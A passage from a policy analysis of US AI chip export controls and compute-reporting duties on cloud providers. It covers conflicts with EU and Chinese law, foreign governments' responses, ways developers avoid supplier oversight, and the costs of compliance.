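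International law generally lets a country regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do. If a Japanese company rents out chips in Osaka to a Chinese developer, the company is not American and the rental does not take place in the United States. The US connection to the deal is the hardware, and other governments have previously disputed that such a connection is enough to justify US regulation. In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested, and a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union despite the US embargo. President Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions that November.

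The Osaka company could face a similar conflict. If it cancelled the rental to comply with the BIS rule, the Chinese developer could sue in Japan, where the judge might not accept an American regulation as an excuse for breaking a Japanese contract. The company's best defence would be a clause allowing it to stop the service if export law required this. The US government can put pressure on the company without going to a Japanese court, by stopping it from getting more chips.

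American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. That presumption does little to protect a foreign company that re-exports a chip, because Congress expressly authorised controls on re-exports and transfers abroad. It could help a company that only provides a service, which is another reason it matters whether a rental counts as a transfer.

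### Conflicts with European data law

An American provider with European customers can face two contradictory duties. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. In the Act's findings, Congress acknowledged that foreign law may prohibit disclosures that US law requires, and it recommended international agreements as a solution. The Act deals with legal process in individual cases and does not authorise routine reports on customers.

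The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, such as the names of a company's owners and the email addresses of its engineers, but not the company's chip-hours as such. A provider needs a legal basis to disclose personal data, and a legal obligation counts as one only if it comes from EU or member-state law. Under Article 48, a foreign agency's order to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, although a provider may be able to use other grounds for the transfer.

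One of those grounds is an important public interest that EU or national law recognises. A provider could argue that the EU shares the aim of a compute report, since its own AI Act singles out models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This argument is reasonable for an occasional report but less convincing for monthly reports, because European regulators interpret the exceptions narrowly.

The penalties give a provider a strong reason to take the European rules seriously. Under the January 2024 draft, a provider that failed to report a $140 million contract (70 million chip-hours at $2 an hour) would face a maximum civil penalty of $280 million. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue for an unlawful transfer, or €4 billion for a provider with revenue of €100 billion. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum in both jurisdictions.

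The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud services since September 2025. It requires providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data stored in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law, including the protection of trade secrets. Without an international agreement, a foreign demand should be specific, for example by referring to particular suspects or violations. A standing duty to send every large customer's logs to the US government would probably not be specific enough.

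The American government could avoid much of the conflict by relying on European authorities to collect the data. Allison and Triolo's multilateral scheme would allow this, because developers would report to their own governments. Allison and Triolo also warned that unilateral rules could give European activists another ground for challenging data flows between the EU and the United States.

### How other governments have responded

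European governments have objected more to losing access to chips than to the principle of export control. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put only ten of the EU's 27 members in its top tier, and two European commissioners publicly expressed concern the day it came out. That August, in a joint statement on trade, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt security requirements in line with American ones. But the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would favour cloud providers whose services foreign governments cannot shut off.

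Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it acts against companies that break its own laws or use the country to evade foreign ones. In February 2025, for example, its police and customs began investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when they bought servers. Officials can prove a false declaration without applying American law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong also said in November 2026 that his government could help American officials check companies in Singapore, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

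Wong also said that Singapore tracks how its data centres use advanced chips. This is a fairly small task because, according to 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but only about 1% of the chips were in use there. Most went straight from the factory to other countries.

Malaysia has much less information. In July 2025, it began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips, but these permits don't show who brought the chips in. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips". He asked Washington for a list. A duty on suppliers has given sellers and BIS some of this information, which Malaysia lacks.

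Malaysia's government has still chosen to comply. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It also promised to tell operators not to host or serve companies the US had blacklisted, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Data-centre and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so the country could lose a great deal if American chips stopped arriving.

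China rejects the rules. The day after BIS released the remote access rule, the foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* points out that a US-China trade truce was due to expire in January 2027, so both sides had something to lose.

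A supplier may also be unable to comply with both American and Chinese law. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might violate China's law against foreign sanctions. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. The H200 rule of January 2026 requires the seller to send BIS a list of a Chinese buyer's planned remote users. The buyer might need the Chinese government's permission to supply the list, which would let the government block the sale or decide what BIS learns.

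### Two reports compared

Suppose an American cloud provider rents 100,000 H100s in its Irish data centre to a French developer for 29 days, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. The government could ask for either a summary or the workload logs. The summary would give the developer's name, address and owners, and the total chip-hours used, about 70 million. The logs would show when each job started and stopped, how heavily each chip was used, and which programs and files the engineers used. If the provider recorded nine readings per chip every second, as Rahman and Tajdari did in their experiment, the logs would hold more than 2 trillion readings.

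| Limit | Identity and chip-hours | Workload logs |
|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act | Routine reports need consent or a new exception; a subpoena would get the identity and arguably the chip-hours | Routine reports need the same; otherwise a court order, and probably a warrant for file names |
| Fourth Amendment | Probably satisfied, as in *Shultz* and *Miller* | Doubtful as a routine demand, after *Patel* and the Airbnb case |
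| First Amendment | Probably satisfied, since the report is factual and goes only to an agency | Probably satisfied if the provider need not interpret the logs |
| Liability for the customer's acts | Little added risk | More evidence of what the provider knew, but *Taamneh* and *Cox* require more than knowledge |
| GDPR | Covers the owners' names | Covers engineers' user names and IP addresses |
| EU Data Act | Weak objection, since the total reveals little | Strong objection, since the logs may reveal trade secrets |

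Congress could remove the main American obstacle to the first report by adding a short exception to the SCA, limited to customers above a high threshold. The provider would still need a European legal basis for naming the French developer's owners, but it could reduce the problem by reporting only the company's name at first. The January 2024 proposal would have required more than this. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024) explains that a provider would have had to report if it had reason to know that the customer might train a model capable of helping hackers. The provider would have to predict what a model it cannot see could do, so this requirement is open to the speech objection that reporting chip-hours avoids.

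If the first report raised questions, officials could ask the developer for the logs, because the Stored Communications Act (SCA) restricts what providers give the government but not what customers disclose about themselves. An American agency may have no power over a company in France, but the European Commission supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and could question the company for its own purposes. The provider would have to keep the logs in the meantime. The SCA already lets an American agency require a provider to preserve its records for 90 days while the agency seeks legal process, and then for another 90. The total is about six times the length of the training run.

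## Ways around the suppliers, and the costs of regulating them

Officials can ask a cloud provider to preserve its logs only if the developer rents from one, but several leading developers mostly use their own companies' chips. Other developers use Chinese chips that American officials cannot easily control, or need so little computing power that no supplier would notice them.

### Developers that own their chips

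For roughly half of the computing power that the five leading AI developers had at the end of 2025, no independent cloud provider can compare the developer's reports with its own records. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 52%. The share without an outside provider is a little lower because Meta also rents some chips.

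SpaceX and Meta still buy most of their chips from Nvidia, which can check the two companies at the time of sale. Google needs outside suppliers less. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that chips Google designed provide about three quarters of its computing power. Broadcom, which helps develop and supply these chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire capacity nine months earlier, although Google also rents many of its chips to other companies.

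Developers that rent most of their computing power are also seeking alternatives to Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. According to NDTV Profit, Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of future computing agreements with leading developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. Cost and supply probably explain most of this shift, since the law still places few duties on suppliers when they sell or rent chips to American developers.

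A developer that designs its own chips no longer has an independent chip designer checking it, but it still needs a foundry such as TSMC, which could tell a government how many chips it made for each client. The government could also require reports from the owners of large clusters, as BIS proposed in September 2024. But the owners would be reporting on themselves, which is the weakness that supplier duties are meant to correct. Outside evidence can expose some false reports. For example, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres partly from satellite images and visible cooling equipment. This can reveal an undeclared data centre, but not what its owner is training there.

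### Chinese chips and clouds

A Chinese developer can rent Chinese chips from a Chinese cloud provider inside China. BIS has warned that using Huawei's AI chips may violate US export rules, but it cannot inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This route is open now, although the supply of chips limits it. The table compares each company's total output and one of its main chips, using Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

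| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Combined power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed with 4-bit numbers, in operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | 13.5 × 10^15 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Huawei's combined output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4%, assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, and expected the figure to fall to 2% in 2027.

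Memory supply limits Huawei's chip output more than processor supply does. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, Huawei's main foundry, could make the processors for millions of Ascend chips with less than half of its advanced capacity. But China makes little high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smugglers. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Controls on memory suppliers therefore affect even developers that buy no American chips.

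However, a small share of world supply can be enough to train a large model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations, California's threshold, in about 36 days. If weaker software reduced utilisation to 25%, the run would take 58 days. The site has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, so a Chinese developer using it would struggle to match the biggest American runs.

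Software is the other obstacle. Epoch AI expects that Chinese developers will probably prefer to train on Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models. This may be changing. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, and the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is plausible.

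### Training spread over many small sites

Some developers train models on computers that belong to many different people and are connected over the internet, so no single supplier sees more than a small part of the run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest such runs, including Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience 40B, used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations. California's threshold is about 170 times the top of that range, and the EU's is about 17 times. These figures were published in December 2025, and somebody may have completed a larger run since.

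Slow connections are the main technical problem in training a model across many sites, or nodes. Epoch AI calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about 5,000 years to train over ordinary home internet links with conventional methods. Researchers have reduced the delay by letting each node work alone for longer before it exchanges results with the others. The nodes' copies of the model then diverge, which makes the training less efficient. Going from one node to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the computing power by 1.5.

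Epoch AI extends this loss to larger networks. Reaching 10,000 nodes takes about 4.4 eightfold increases, each of which multiplies the operations needed by 1.5, for a total factor of 1.5^4.4, or about 6. A network of that size would therefore need 6 × 10^26 operations to match a model that one data centre could train with 10^26. The largest active network Epoch AI found performed about 9 × 10^17 useful operations a second. At that rate, the run would take 21 years. The factor of 6 is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained a large model on 10,000 nodes.

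These networks have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to obtain enough chips this decade. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. A network backed by as much money as Bitcoin's could go much further, though investors would have to prefer it to an ordinary data centre, which is more efficient.

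*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community networks from a large company that trains one model across several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could run a 10-gigawatt training job across a dozen sites. Such a company knows the total computing power it is using, so it can report the run. The law only needs to require the company to add the sites together, as the remote access rule does for "linked data centres".

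### Models copied or improved with little compute

A developer can also start from a model that someone else has trained. In *distillation*, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The resulting model outperformed an early version of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model on competition mathematics. At 40% utilisation, this training used about 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of California's threshold. But most of the model's ability came from its original training, and the test covered a narrow range of problems.

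Larger companies may be using the same method. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, training a model with DeepSeek V3's 37 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 7 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/14,000 of the threshold.

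A cloud provider would probably miss this, as it would other fine-tuning. The company that hosts the stronger model is more likely to notice, because it sees the accounts and the requests. Identity checks on access to models would therefore help more than checks on chip rentals, though they would not help with models whose weights anyone can download.

Copying depends on somebody first training a strong model with a great deal of computing power. If a regulator found that model early, it could require the developer to protect it, which would gain some time before others caught up.

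### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Better methods reduce the computing power a developer needs even without copying. If the requirement for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need this many after *t* years:

10^26 / *g*^*t*

| Value of *g* | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | Time until the requirement has fallen tenfold |
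|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

After two years, a developer could train the same model with about a ninth of the original operations if *g* is 3, or a thirty-sixth if *g* is 6. A law that still had a threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover the model in either case. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would just cover it if *g* is 3, but not if *g* is 6.

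Researchers do not know *g* precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This gives a *g* of about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Their data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, so they leave out later gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could make the true figure higher. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that much of the measured improvement appears only in large models. If so, *g* is lower for small developers, who are the most likely to stay below a threshold.

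The shortage of chips may speed up this erosion. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) argues that scarcity probably encouraged many of the efficient methods that Chinese developers have published. Developers anywhere can use these methods.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the largest training runs grow too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that better methods make existing capabilities cheaper for everyone, but also let the developers with the most computing power reach new capabilities first. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, a threshold of 10^26 covers that model. Other developers can reach the same capability below the threshold only after the computing power it requires has fallen tenfold. This gives the regulator about two years' warning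 if *g* is 3 and 15 months if it is 6, as the last column of the table shows.

The warning gets longer as the largest runs move further above the threshold. They appear to be doing so, given Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year, but that rate may not last, because a single run cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips for long. Epoch AI also finds that the combined power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A supplier's report cannot stop later developers from reaching the same capability, so the warning is useful only if officials spend the time preparing, for example by testing the first model and fixing the weaknesses it could exploit.

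### Who pays for compliance

The fixed cost of a compliance programme takes a larger share of revenue from a small cloud provider than from a large one. BIS's high estimate for its 2024 proposal comes to about $45,000 a year per provider for learning the rules and for writing, updating and certifying a programme, excluding the cost of checking customers. That would be 4.5% of revenue for a provider with sales of $1 million and 0.0045% for one with sales of $1 billion.

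Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have a limited effect on competition, because it would cover only providers with very large AI infrastructure and customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That seems right for a threshold of 10^26 operations. The remote access rule applies to much smaller companies. A foreign data centre with 1,000 H100s can exceed the rule's limit but would earn at most $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Three compliance staff costing $200,000 each would use 3.4% of that revenue. A provider with a million chips could employ a team a hundred times larger for 0.34% of its revenue.

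Small providers may also be less able to negotiate with chip sellers. If they leave the market or sell to larger providers, regulators will have fewer companies to supervise, but customers who are refused service or suspended by mistake will have fewer alternatives.

### Delays and lost sales

Slow licensing also costs lawful buyers money. If a Malaysian data centre with no covered customers waits 90 days for 10,000 chips, it loses about $43 million in rental income at $2 per chip-hour, and may have to pay for an empty building meanwhile. Long waits are plausible. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stuck at BIS, and an unnamed official called the backlog the worst in more than 30 years.

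Sellers lose some customers altogether. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter to July 2025, and its total H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. But Nvidia's revenue from data-centre processors was $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier. When buyers elsewhere want more chips than TSMC can make, a seller can replace much of its lost business. The loss would matter more in a weaker market, or if it helped a competitor grow.

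### Whether buyers build around a chokepoint

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how such competitors can arise. When most of a network's traffic passes through a few hubs, a government with power over the hubs can monitor the traffic (the panopticon effect) or cut others off (the chokepoint effect). Their main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. They warn that other countries may respond by building networks that avoid the hubs. Reporting duties on cloud providers would produce the panopticon effect and export licences produce the chokepoint effect, so both could give foreign buyers a reason to switch to other suppliers.

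Evidence from China supports much of this argument. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 55% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and at 34% in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 chips to 572,000 in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60% in 2026.

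These shares are based on the number of chips, not their computing power. IDC also did not say which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips, so Nvidia's share from lawful sales may be below 34%.

China's switch away from US chips has also proved hard to reverse. By the time the US allowed H200 sales, the Chinese government was already steering companies towards domestic chips, and it now requires them to seek approval before importing Nvidia's. The US controls on AI chips were only part of the cause, since China had set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of them. But the controls probably made China's leaders more determined and gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia.

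Yet China has replaced American chips much more successfully in its own market than in the overall production of computing power. To build a rival to Nvidia, it also needs advanced lithography machines and memory, which the United States and its allies also restrict. This supply chain is much harder to reproduce than a payment-messaging system. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) still rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud services, but judges China to be level in AI models. American control of the suppliers has therefore not produced a comparable lead in models.

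The Gulf states have moved closer to American suppliers. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Both companies accepted the conditions because they wanted the best chips, and Huawei had none as good. Huawei also has few chips to spare. Inc. Russia reports that shortages led Huawei to raise the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, although the same report mentions Malaysia and Egypt as possible markets. If Huawei can eventually export in large numbers, Gulf buyers will have a better alternative to American chips the next time Washington asks for concessions.

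Europe still buys American chips, even though its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would favour local cloud providers. Europe's fastest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, uses about 24,000 Nvidia processors. European officials have reasons besides US export controls to want local providers, including privacy and industrial policy. A European ministry that switches from an American cloud provider to a local one may escape American demands for its records, but the local provider will still need Nvidia's chips and have to follow US export rules to get them.
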